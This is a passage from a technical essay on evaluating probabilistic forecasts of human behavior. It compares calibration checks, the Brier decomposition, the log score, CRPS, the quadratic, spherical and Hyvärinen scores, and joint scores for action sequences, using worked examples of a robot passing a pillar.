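The shape of the histogram can suggest what is wrong with a forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, associate a U shape with forecasts that are too narrow, a hump with forecasts that are too wide, and a triangle with bias. Missing a split in behavior also affects the shape. Suppose a developer uses the bell curve from the open square (centered on −0.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.98 m) as a forecast at the pillar. People who pass at −1 m have a PIT value of 0.21 and those who pass at +1 m have a value of 0.89, so the histogram has two isolated columns.

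### Calibrated and nearly useless

A forecast that repeats the overall frequency every time, known in meteorology as the climatological forecast, is always calibrated. If 60% of people walk to the left of the pillar, a model that assigns each person a 60% chance of going left passes every check described so far.

Now suppose the robot can see where people are looking. Of 100 people, 60 look left, and 54 of them pass on the left. The other 40 look right, and 6 of them pass on the left. Overall, 60% still pass on the left, but a model that uses gaze can forecast a 90% chance of this for people looking left and 15% for people looking right. The robot then takes the right side for someone looking left, with an expected loss of 1, and the left side for someone looking right, with an expected loss of 1.5. The average is 1.2. The base-rate model's "correct weights" are correct only for a robot that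 can't see where people are looking, and with them the robot waits for everyone, at a loss of 3.

Rare events make base-rate forecasts look even better. A human model that gives each of the coding agent's single-action requests a 97% chance of approval is calibrated, but it can't distinguish one request from another. Its Brier score of 0.058 still looks excellent next to the 0.48 at the pillar.

### Splitting the Brier score

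The Brier score can be split so that calibration and the ability to tell cases apart show up separately. Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, published this split in 1973. The derivation starts by grouping together all the cases with the same forecast. Let *w_k* be the share of cases that have forecast *p_k*, and let *o_k* be how often left happened among them. The formula for the expected Brier score applies within each group, with *o_k* in place of *q*, so the average over all cases is

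$$2\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2+2\sum_k w_k\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

Let *ō* be the overall frequency of left, which is the weighted average of the *o_k*. The average of *o_k*² is *ō*² plus the variance of the *o_k*, so the second sum becomes *ō*(1 − *ō*) minus that variance. This gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{2\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{2\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{2\,\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

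Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the frequency of left differs between the groups the model separates, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how people behave overall and is the same for every model.

Another model uses gaze but is underconfident, forecasting 65% for people looking left and 40% for people looking right. The uncertainty is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for every model.

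| Human model | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Robot's true average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, calibrated (90% and 15%) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Gaze, timid (65% and 40%) | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.335 | 3 |
| Base rate (60% for everyone) | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Certainly left | 0.32 | 0 | 0.80 | 4 |

The timid model has a much better Brier score than the base rate, yet the robot does no better with it, because both of its forecasts lie between 0.3 and 0.7, where waiting seems best. Replacing 65% with 90% and 40% with 15% would fix this, because the timid model separates people exactly as well as the calibrated one. No such relabeling can help the base-rate model. A developer who looked only at the ECE would wrongly pick the base-rate model, which has an ECE of 0, over the timid model, which has an ECE of 0.25.

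*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains how to find the same parts without the formula, by comparing the scores of the original forecast, a recalibrated version and the base rate. Recalibrating the timid model lowers its score from 0.335 to 0.21, and the difference of 0.125 is the reliability. The recalibrated version scores 0.27 better than the base rate, which is the resolution.

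This split helps explain Finley's results. If we read his forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, their Brier score is 0.068, against 0.036 for Gilbert's rule of never predicting a tornado. The uncertainty is 0.036. Finley did separate dangerous days from safe ones, which lowered his score by the resolution of 0.005, but his certainty raised it by the reliability of 0.037. If he had given 28% for each warning and 0.9% for each all-clear, he would have scored 0.031 and beaten Gilbert's rule. His resolution is 14.2% of the uncertainty, which matches Doolittle's 0.142 exactly because the formulas are algebraically the same when there are two forecasts and two outcomes. Doolittle had therefore found the ratio 65 years before Brier's paper.

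The figure of 0.031 makes Finley look slightly too good, because the 28% and 0.9% come from the same forecasts that are being scored. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns of the general problem that splitting an average score computed from a finite record makes the gain from recalibration look too large. A developer can avoid this by fitting the correction on one set of people and scoring it on another.

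Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way, with that score's entropy and divergence in place of the Brier terms. For the log score, the base rate at the pillar has an uncertainty of 0.971 bits, gaze removes 0.446, and the calibrated gaze model scores the remaining 0.525. He also showed that better information can't reduce resolution. A forecaster who could imitate another's forecasts from their own, adding randomness where needed, has at least as much resolution as the other. A robot that sees people's eyes can always ignore them, so the extra information can't worsen its expected score if its model is recalibrated.

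### Sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcome. A forecast of "certainly left" is as sharp as possible even if it is wrong, so sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

The split of the Brier score shows why this works for a choice between left and right. If a model is calibrated, each *o_k* equals *p_k*, and the expected score is the average of 2*p_k*(1 − *p_k*). This average is small when the forecasts are close to 0 or 1, so among calibrated models, the sharper one on this measure always has the better Brier score. The calibrated gaze model gets 0.18 for people looking left and 0.255 for people looking right, which averages to 0.21.

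For continuous quantities the rule is harder to justify, because calibration has several definitions. One of the weaker ones requires a flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasts that meet this requirement but are sharper, on average, than the true distributions. They conjectured that a strong enough form of calibration would rule out such forecasts, but deliberately stated the conjecture loosely.

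### Flat histograms that hide errors

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warned meteorologists that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat rank histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example and named it "Hamill's forecaster" after its inventor. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew an average from a standard bell curve, then drew the outcome from a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Hamill's forecaster knows the average each time, as an ideal forecaster would, but always makes one of three mistakes, picked at random: the forecast is half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or in the right place but 30% too wide.

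Every one of these forecasts is wrong, but the histogram is almost perfectly flat because their errors offset one another. Forecasts that are too high pile up PIT values at one end, those that are too low pile them up at the other, and those that are too wide fill in the center. The forecaster's 90% ranges contained the outcome 89.5% of the time. The log score, using natural logarithms, was worse for Hamill's forecaster (1.52) than for the ideal one (1.41). A base-rate forecaster also had a flat histogram and scored 1.75.

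A human model could easily have errors of this kind, such as placing pedestrians too far left in the morning, when they walk towards a station, and too far right in the evening, when they walk home. The pooled histogram can also lead a developer to the wrong repair. Large shifts in opposite directions push PIT values to both ends, producing the U shape that usually means the forecasts are too narrow. Widening the forecasts would leave both shifts in place.

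The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each kind of situation, which *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* calls stratification. The morning and evening histograms would then slope in opposite directions. Grouping also reveals the base-rate model's error at the pillar, where it gives people looking left a 60% chance of going left, although 90% of them do. The groups must be based on something known before the person acts. Among people who turned out to go left, the frequency of left is 100%, so even the true probabilities would look miscalibrated. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, so some errors will remain too small or too rare to detect.

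### Ranking two wrong models

Nobody knows the true distribution of human behavior, so in practice a developer compares models that are all wrong to some degree. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in expectation. Which of two imperfect models scores better can depend on the shape of the arch used to build the score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank such models differently even with unlimited data, and that the choice of score should therefore depend on the application.

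Even when the scores favor the same model, that model can lead to the worse action. Suppose the robot at the pillar can't see people's eyes, and a developer has two models to choose from. One gives left 75%, and the other, which has the swapped weights, gives left 40%. The true probability is 60%, so the 75% model is closer, and it has the better Brier score (0.525 against 0.56) and log score (1.049 bits against 1.088). But with a 75% forecast, going right has an expected cost of 2.5, so the robot goes right, and its true expected cost is 4. With the swapped weights, the robot waits, at a cost of 3.

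## Which score suits a forecast with several separate peaks?

Some of the largest differences between proper scores arise when a forecast has several peaks. Meteorologists have debated this mostly for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which they commonly use for quantities such as temperature and wind speed. Critics object that the CRPS can give a forecast its best score when the outcome falls where the forecast put almost no probability. That is true, but the problem is less serious than it first seems, and for some decisions the CRPS gives the more useful model the better score.

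### Weather forecasts that split in two

To make a probability forecast, a weather center runs its computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble. The differences grow over several days. The runs usually spread out around a single value, but sometimes they form two clusters. If some runs develop a cyclone that draws in warm air and the others don't, the forecast temperatures for a town in its path form a warm cluster and a cooler one. Sea ice may also produce two clusters, because it insulates the air from the warmer ocean.

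Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021), in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, looked for such splits in five years of 46-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each forecast had 50 runs. The researchers placed a small bell curve on each run's temperature and added the curves to get a smooth density. When they drew 50 values from a distribution with only one peak, the smooth density still had two about 20% of the time. They therefore also required each peak to contain at least five runs, and the dip between the peaks to be no more than about 85% as high as one of them. These conditions cut false alarms to about 5%.

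By this test, a global average of 9.1% of forecasts were bimodal in the first week, 10.2% in weeks two and three, and 8.9% in weeks four and five. False alarms could account for a good part of those averages, but the rate passed 30% in some regions, including parts of the North Atlantic and central South America. In much of Canada and northern Russia, the two peaks were more than 15 °C apart on average in winter. The ensemble's mean tended to lie near the dip between the peaks, so a forecaster who reported the mean would have given a temperature that few runs produced.

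Bertossa and colleagues did not test whether the real temperatures fell into two groups, as the forecasts did. They left that for later work, partly because the usual scores handled two-peaked forecasts poorly.

### Four scores for a position

When the outcome is a position or a temperature, the forecast is a density *f*. Its cumulative distribution *F*(*x*) is the probability that the outcome is at or below *x*. The log score is −log *f*(*y*), where *y* is the outcome. The CRPS uses *F* instead, and it has two equivalent forms:

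$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

In the integral, each *x* is a threshold, and *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below it. The term 𝟏{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference between the two is a Brier score (without the factor of 2), and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds.

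In the other form, *X* and *X*′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The term E|*X* − *y*| is the average error of a random draw, and on its own it always favors a forecast with no spread. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws rewards spread just enough to make the score strictly proper. A single-value forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its distance from the outcome. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and a developer can estimate it from samples alone.

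At the pillar, the correct model has *F* = 0.6 everywhere between −1 and +1. If the person goes left, the gap is 0.4 over a stretch of 2 m, so the CRPS is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. If they go right, it is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The model's average is 0.48, compared with 0.56 for the swapped weights, 0.80 for "certainly left" and 0.96 for "the middle". The first three averages match the Brier scores because the sides are 2 m apart. "The middle" had the worst possible Brier score, but its CRPS is only its average distance from where people walk.

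The quadratic and spherical scores use the density:

$$\text{Quadratic}=-2f(y)+\int f(x)^2dx,\qquad \text{Spherical}=-\frac{f(y)}{\sqrt{\int f(x)^2dx}}$$

The negative of the density at the outcome, −*f*(*y*), is a simpler score, but it is improper because a forecaster could improve it by putting all the density on the most likely spot. The quadratic and spherical scores cancel this incentive by using the integral of *f*², which is large for concentrated forecasts. The quadratic score adds the integral as a penalty, and the spherical score divides by its square root. For a list of actions, a sum replaces the integral, and the quadratic score is then the Brier score minus 1. Some meteorologists call the quadratic score for densities the "proper linear" score.

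### East or west, but not calm

Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015) made the best-known case against the CRPS in *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*. They imagined a forecast of strong wind from either the east or the west. Its density is an equal mix of two bell curves centered on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The density at 0, which represents calm air, is about 1/1,500 of the density at either peak.

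The log score is 0.3 bits if the outcome falls on a peak and 10.9 bits if it falls at 0. The CRPS ranks these two outcomes in the opposite order. It is 0.53 on a peak and 0.43 at 0, which is its best value for any outcome.

The CRPS depends on the outcome *y* only through the average distance E|*X* − *y*|, which is smallest at the forecast's median. With two equal peaks, the median is in the middle of the gap between them, so an outcome there gets the best score. Suppose the forecast puts probability one half on each of −1 and +1. Between those values *F* is 0.5, so its squared difference from the outcome's step function, which is 0 below the outcome and 1 above it, is always 0.25. The CRPS is therefore 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for any outcome from −1 to +1, and an outcome at either possible value scores no better than one the forecast ruled out.

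With weights of 0.45 on the left peak and 0.55 on the right, the log score is best at the taller peak, +1, and the CRPS is best near 0.667. This is less of a problem than in the symmetric case, because 0.667 is on the inner slope of the taller peak, where the density is still about 40% of its maximum. The problem is more serious at the smaller peak. Under the correct model at the pillar, walking straight into the pillar would get a CRPS of 0.52, better than the 0.72 for passing on the right, although the model assigns a 40% probability to passing on the right and none to hitting the pillar. Bertossa and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with peaks at −3 (75%) and +3 (25%), where an outcome at 0 scored better than one at +3.

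The CRPS can mislead a developer who tunes a model. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) considers outcomes that always land close to 0 and a model with two peaks a fixed distance apart, which the developer can only slide left or right together. Minimizing the log score puts one peak over the outcomes, while minimizing the CRPS centers the pair on 0, so both peaks miss. Smith and colleagues call scoring with the CRPS "unreasonable if not unacceptable".

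Du formalized the complaint by calling a score "implausible" if, for any ratio *r* above 1, one forecast can give an outcome *r* times the density that another gives it and still score worse. Du showed that the CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score all have this property. Suppose one forecast is a bell curve centered on −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, another is a bell curve centered on +3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is −4.5. The first forecast gives the outcome billions of times more density than the second, but its quadratic score is worse, at 0.55 against 0.28, because it is more concentrated and so has a larger integral of *f*².

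The log score can't do this because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability or density given to what happened. With more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper local score, apart from rescaled versions of itself. (With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score is local.) Du lists two more advantages. First, a difference in log scores is easy to interpret. A difference of one bit means that one model gave what happened twice the probability that the other did, on average, and half a bit means about 41% more. Second, the difference stays the same if the developer changes the scale of measurement. A CRPS ranking can change with the scale. In one of Du's examples, one forecast gets the better CRPS when it is computed from wind speeds, and the other does when it is computed from the cubes of those speeds, which determine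 wind power. Similarly, two developers who use the CRPS to score predictions of a user's reply time could choose different models if one measures the time in seconds and the other uses a logarithmic scale.

### Too wide or too narrow

Proper scores also rank some single-peaked forecasts differently. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two models have the right center, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other has a standard deviation of 0.5. Du compared such pairs under four scores. The table shows how much each model's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution.

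| Score | Twice too wide | Twice too narrow | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (bits) | 0.46 | 1.16 | Wide |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 | Wide |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 | Narrow |

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that the last three results hold for any shape of distribution, not just bell curves, and for any factor. Their argument for the CRPS is short. The CRPS divergence between two distributions is the integral of the squared gap between their cumulative distributions:

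$$d(F,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2dx$$

Swapping *F* and *G* leaves this divergence unchanged, and stretching the axis by a factor of 2 doubles it. A forecast of width 2 for a truth of width 1 therefore has the same divergence as a forecast of width 1 for a truth of width 2, which is twice the divergence of a forecast of width 1/2 for a truth of width 1. The score thus favors a forecast half as wide as the truth over one twice as wide. For the quadratic score, stretching the axis by 2 halves the divergence, so the wider forecast is favored instead.

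The log score favors the wide forecast for most, but not all, of the familiar distribution families. The same tendency appears in real competitions to forecast Covid-19 deaths and, in a large contest, retail sales. Competitors with relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS.

A robot leaves people too little room if its forecast is too narrow, and waits when it could have moved if its forecast is too wide. A developer who picks models by CRPS is more likely to choose an overconfident model, whose forecasts are too narrow.

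### What the critics leave out

Forecasters can't exploit the low CRPS in the gap between the peaks, because they don't choose the outcome. If the wind is always calm, a forecast of exactly 0 has a CRPS near zero and beats the two-peaked forecast's 0.43. If the wind is at −1 or +1 with equal probability, a forecast of 0 has a CRPS of 1, while a forecast that gives each value half the probability has 0.5. The true distribution scores best in both cases, as it must under any proper score. Smith and colleagues accept this. They object to how CRPS compares imperfect models, which are the only kind that developers of human models ever compare.

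For many decisions, a near miss is better than a distant one, but the log score doesn't account for this. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts of how many hospital beds will be needed. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The number needed turns out to be 190. The first forecast gets the better log score (9.37 against 9.69, in natural logarithms, where lower is better) because it is wider and gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on a close approximation to the CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is also better). A hospital that planned for all but the worst 5% of cases would have prepared 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful, though neither was close.

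In the pillar example, the log score can pick the model that leads to the worse action. Suppose people's paths vary slightly on each side, so each side is a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. One model has the correct two peaks but gives the left one a probability of 85% instead of 60%. The other misses the split and predicts one broad bell curve centered on −0.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.98 m.

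| Human model | Log score, excess over truth (bits) | CRPS, excess over truth (m) | Robot's choice | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, 85% left | 0.26 | 0.118 | Go right | 4 |
| One broad curve | 2.33 | 0.079 | Wait | 3 |

The two-peaked model gets a much better log score, because the broad curve spreads its density over places where nobody walks. But the broad curve gets a better CRPS and leads to a lower loss for the robot. The robot's decision depends only on which side of the pillar the person will be on. The broad curve puts 58% of its probability on the left, which is close to the truth, so the robot correctly waits.

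If the robot's task is instead to put down a box within 30 cm of the pillar's center, the two-peaked model is better because it correctly shows the space as free. The broad curve gives a 24% chance that someone will walk there, when in fact nobody does. The CRPS therefore suits decisions that depend on how much probability lies on either side of some point, and the log score is better at detecting a model that assigns probability to an empty gap.

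The log score also has practical drawbacks. One is the infinite penalty it gave "certainly left". The organizers of a flu forecasting contest capped the score to avoid such penalties, but Bracher and colleagues point out that the capped score is no longer proper. Smith and colleagues regard the infinite penalty as useful. One of them works in insurance, where models that gave possible events zero probability have caused serious losses. The group suggests that forecasters give every outcome at least a small probability. That works well for a short list of actions, but for positions the developer also has to decide how quickly the density should fall off away from the peaks, and outliers can then dominate the average score.

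A model that only generates samples doesn't provide a density to score. The developer has to estimate one, usually by placing a small bell curve on every sample, as Bertossa and colleagues did. The result depends on the width of the curves. The CRPS doesn't require this estimate, which helps explain why it is popular with meteorologists, whose forecasts usually start as a set of model runs.

Training on the log score can also be unstable, because the score can diverge when a network predicts a very small variance. Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026) found this in *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, where they trained networks to estimate several properties of clouds from satellite images. Networks trained on the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several dimensions, had smaller errors. Their networks could only produce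 single-peaked forecasts, so we can infer little from this result about how well either score works for forecasts with separate peaks.

Bertossa and colleagues compared the log score and the CRPS on the distribution with 75% of its probability around −3 and 25% around +3. They drew ensembles of 50 samples from it and turned each ensemble into two densities, a single bell curve and a smooth curve that could have two peaks. The second is clearly closer to the true distribution. The log score needed about 70 sets of forecasts to show this with 95% confidence, while the CRPS needed more than 16,000. The log score's advantage depends on having enough samples in each ensemble to estimate the density well. With fewer than about 15 samples, it no longer needed fewer sets of forecasts than the CRPS.

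Each score was also used to correct a two-peaked forecast whose peaks were both too far to the left. Correcting it with the log score brought it very close to the true distribution, while correcting it with the CRPS left it too wide and too far to the right.

### The cost of wrong weights

A model of human behavior often has the right peaks but gives them the wrong weights. Scores differ in how much they penalize this error. To work out the penalties, suppose there are two narrow peaks a distance *D* apart, people take the left one with probability *q*, and the model gives it probability *p*.

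For the CRPS, the excess over the true distribution's score is the integral of the squared gap between the cumulative distributions. To the left of both peaks they are both 0, and to the right of both they are both 1. Between the peaks, the model's is *p* and the true one is *q*. The excess is therefore

$$d_{\text{CRPS}}=D\,(p-q)^2$$

For the swapped weights at the pillar, this is 2 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.08, which is the difference between 0.56 and 0.48. With more than two peaks, each gap adds its length times the squared error in the total probability to its left.

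For the log score, only the density at the outcome counts. If the person goes left, the true density there is *q* times the height of the curve for that side, and the model's is *p* times the same height. The height cancels, so the excess is the same as if left and right were two words on a list, and the distance *D* doesn't matter. For the swapped weights:

| Distance between the two sides | CRPS excess (m) | Log score excess (bits) |
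|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 2 m | 0.08 | 0.117 |
| 20 m | 0.8 | 0.117 |

Neither column exactly matches how much the wrong weights matter to the robot. If the sides are only 20 cm apart, the robot has to keep clear of both anyway, so the wrong weights do almost no harm and the small CRPS penalty is about right. Once the sides are far enough apart for the robot to pass on the free one, more distance doesn't make a collision any worse, but the CRPS penalty keeps growing. If a developer averages the CRPS over many places, a few wide squares can outweigh all the narrow corridors, even though the robot is more likely to get in someone's way in a corridor.

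The CRPS and the log score also differ on rare peaks. Suppose that 2% of people turn back at the pillar and end up 2 m from everyone else, and the model gives this a probability of 0.1%. The CRPS excess is 2 × 0.019² = 0.0007 m. It would be the same if half of people turned back and the model gave this a probability of 48.1%. The log score's excess is 0.059 bits in the first case, more than fifty times the 0.001 bits in the second. A developer who wants to check how well a model predicts rare behavior will therefore learn little from the CRPS.

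The quadratic score ignores the distance between separate peaks but depends on their width. For two bell-shaped peaks with the same standard deviation *s*, its excess is (*p* − *q*)²/(*s*√π). With the swapped weights at the pillar, the excess is 0.23 if people on each side keep within about 10 cm of the same line, and 0.45 if they keep within 5 cm. A robot's designer seems to have little reason to want the score to depend on width in this way.

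### A score that misses the weights

The Hyvärinen score is popular in machine learning for a practical reason. Some neural networks can output a number proportional to the density at each point, but adding these numbers up over all points, to make the total equal 1, takes too much computation. The log score requires that total. The Hyvärinen score avoids it by using only the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome:

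$$\text{Hyvärinen}(f,y)=2\,(\ln f)''(y)+\big((\ln f)'(y)\big)^2$$

Multiplying *f* by a constant adds a constant to ln *f*, which changes neither the slope nor the curvature. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, call the score local in a broader sense than the log score, because it depends only on the density right around the outcome. They also show that it is proper. Its divergence is the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log densities.

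Near the left-hand peak, the density is the weight *p* times the curve for that side, so ln *f* is ln *p* plus the log of that curve. Because ln *p* is constant, it doesn't affect the slope. The same is true of the other weight near the right-hand peak. The weights affect the slope only in the gap between the peaks, where the two curves are about equally high and almost no outcomes fall. In the pillar example, with a standard deviation of 10 cm on each side, the expected Hyvärinen scores for the correct and swapped weights differ by far less than a trillionth.

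Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) described this problem in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, illustrate it with bell curves at −5 and +5. When the true weight of the left peak is 0.2, the divergence is practically zero for every weight they tried. They also proved that if the possible outcomes fall into separate regions with no possible outcomes between them, the divergence can be exactly zero for a wrong forecast, so the score isn't strictly proper there. The same problem occurs with counts. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) tests a discrete version of the method on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts. The method recovers the right proportions only when the two distributions overlap.

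The problem affects trained models too. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on four separate clusters with weights from 0.1 to 0.4, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 3.52. When they blended the data with a broad bell curve that filled the gaps, trained the network on the blend and then subtracted the bell curve, the divergence fell to 0.17. In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) instead add different amounts of noise to the data and also train the network to tell which amount a sample received, a task that does depend on the weights.

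For someone planning around people, the weights of the peaks are often the most important part of the forecast. A developer whose model learned from slopes should check those weights with another score, which can be as simple as comparing how often people go left with how often the model predicts they will.

### Actions with no order

A reviewer may approve a request, edit it or reject it. A user may rephrase a question, ask a new one or leave. These actions have no positions on a scale, so the CRPS, which depends on distance, doesn't apply to them. A developer could number them and apply the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for ordered categories, but the result would depend on the numbering.

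Suppose a model gives "approve" and "reject" 50% each and "edit" 0%. If the options are ordered approve, edit, reject, the score is 0.5 whatever the reviewer does, even if they edit. The wind forecast has the same problem when the air is calm. If the order is edit, approve, reject, the score is 1.25 for an edit and 0.25 for either of the others. Because the score depends on the order, it is useful only when the order means something, as it does for a rating from 1 to 5.

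The Hyvärinen score in its usual form needs a slope, so it can't be used here either. The log, Brier and spherical scores remain, and they differ in how they treat the actions the user did not take. Suppose the user leaves. One model gave leaving and rephrasing 50% each, while another gave leaving 45% and eleven other actions 5% each.

| Human model | Log score (bits) | Brier score | Spherical score |
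|---|---|---|---|
| 50% leave, 50% rephrase | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| 45% leave, eleven others at 5% | 1.15 | 0.33 | −0.94 |

The model that gave more probability to what the user did gets the better log score. The other model gets the better Brier and spherical scores, because the first put a lot of probability on a single wrong action. Whether that should count against the first model depends on how the assistant would have acted on the forecast. If it would have prepared at length for a rephrased question, the mistake would have wasted a lot of work. If it prepares only for users who leave, how the model divided the remaining probability doesn't matter.

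When an action is a whole message, the Brier and spherical scores are hard to compute because they need the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible messages, and there are far too many to list. The log score needs only the probability of the message the user wrote, which a language model gives directly. Buchweitz and colleagues note that language modeling relies almost exclusively on the log score, partly for this reason.

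For a short list of unordered actions, the log score is the better default if the assistant must not treat a possible action as impossible, and the Brier score is safer if a few odd cases would otherwise dominate the average. For positions with separate peaks, the log score is the stronger test of whether the peaks are real, if the model has a usable density. It is sensible to use the CRPS as well when the harm from an error depends on its distance, or when there are only a few samples.

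| Score | What improves it | What it punishes most | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | High probability or density at the outcome | Near-zero probability for something that happens, without limit | How far the rest of the forecast was from the outcome |
| Quadratic (Brier for a list) | High probability at the outcome, with the rest spread out | A concentrated forecast that misses | The distance between separate peaks |
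| Spherical | A high density at the outcome for how concentrated the forecast is | A concentrated forecast that misses | The distance between separate peaks, and whether a forecast is too wide or too narrow by the same factor |
| CRPS | The right share of probability on each side of every point | Probability placed far from the outcome | Empty gaps between peaks, and errors in the weights of rare or neighboring peaks |
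| Hyvärinen | The right shape close to the outcome | Peaks that are too narrow or slightly out of place | The weights of well-separated peaks |

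## How can a forecast of a whole sequence of actions be scored?

An assistant usually has to plan around several actions in a row, and a model can forecast each action correctly while getting the sequence wrong. Suppose a corridor has two pillars, one after the other. Half of the people pass both on the left, and half pass both on the right. The correct model gives each of these two sequences 50%. A model that treats the two choices as independent also gives each side 50% at each pillar, but it gives each of the four possible sequences 25%.

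A developer who scores each pillar separately can't tell these models apart. Both give left a probability of 50% at each pillar, which is how often people go left, so both have a log score of 1 bit per pillar. But suppose a robot watches someone pass the first pillar on the left and then meets them at the second. With the correct model, the robot takes the right side and incurs no penalty. With the independent model, the robot still gives each side a probability of 50%, so it waits and incurs a penalty of 3.

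The same mistake can mislead an assistant whose task needs two approvals from the same reviewer. If half of reviewers approve everything and half refuse everything, the chance of two approvals is 50%, but a model that treats the two decisions as independent gives 25%.

*Schrödinger's Cat* (Phan, Wiese and Ommer, 2026) compared two ways of sampling from a model that predicts how objects in a picture will move. One sampled each moment separately, so a path could start in one possible future and continue in another. The other sampled whole paths. When the model was given only two points of the future motion, the final error was 6.0% of the image size for separate sampling and 2.9% for whole paths. With sixteen points, there were fewer possible futures to mix up, and the errors were 2.4% and 1.7%.

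### Treating the sequence as one outcome

A joint score avoids the problem by comparing the whole observed sequence with a forecast of whole sequences. The joint log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that sequence. At the two pillars, the correct model scores 1 bit and the independent model scores 2 bits. With twelve pillars in a row, they would score 1 bit and 12 bits.

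The energy score has the same form as the CRPS, with whole sequences in place of single positions:

$$\text{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

Here *y* is the list of the person's positions, *X* and *X*′ are independent draws of a whole sequence from the forecast, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. If left is −1 and right is +1, the sequences left-left and right-right are √8, or 2.83, apart. A draw from the correct model matches the person half the time and is 2.83 away otherwise, so its average distance is 1.414. Two draws are also 1.414 apart on average, and subtracting half of that leaves a score of 0.707. A draw from the independent model matches the person at both pillars a quarter of the time, at one pillar half the time and at neither a quarter of the time, so its average distance is 1.707. Two draws are also 1.707 apart on average,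 so the score is half of that, 0.854.

The variogram score looks only at how far apart the steps of a sequence are from each other:

$$\text{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2$$

*Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* introduced the variogram score for weather forecasts. The weights *w* let a developer emphasize some pairs of steps, and *p* is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The table uses *p* = 1 and a weight of 1, and adds two more models.

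| Human model | Log score per pillar (bits) | Joint log score (bits) | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 0.854 | 1 |
| Always switches sides | 1 | Infinite | 1.293 | 4 |
| Always left | Infinite | Infinite | 1.414 | 0 |

The model that always switches sides never predicts a sequence that anyone follows, yet it scores as well as the correct model when a developer scores the pillars separately. In the last row, "always left" gets a perfect variogram score of 0 because that score depends only on differences between steps. The variogram score can't detect any error that shifts every step by the same amount, so a developer has to use it alongside a score that can.

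The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each step varies and how strongly the steps move together:

$$\text{DSS}(F,y)=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

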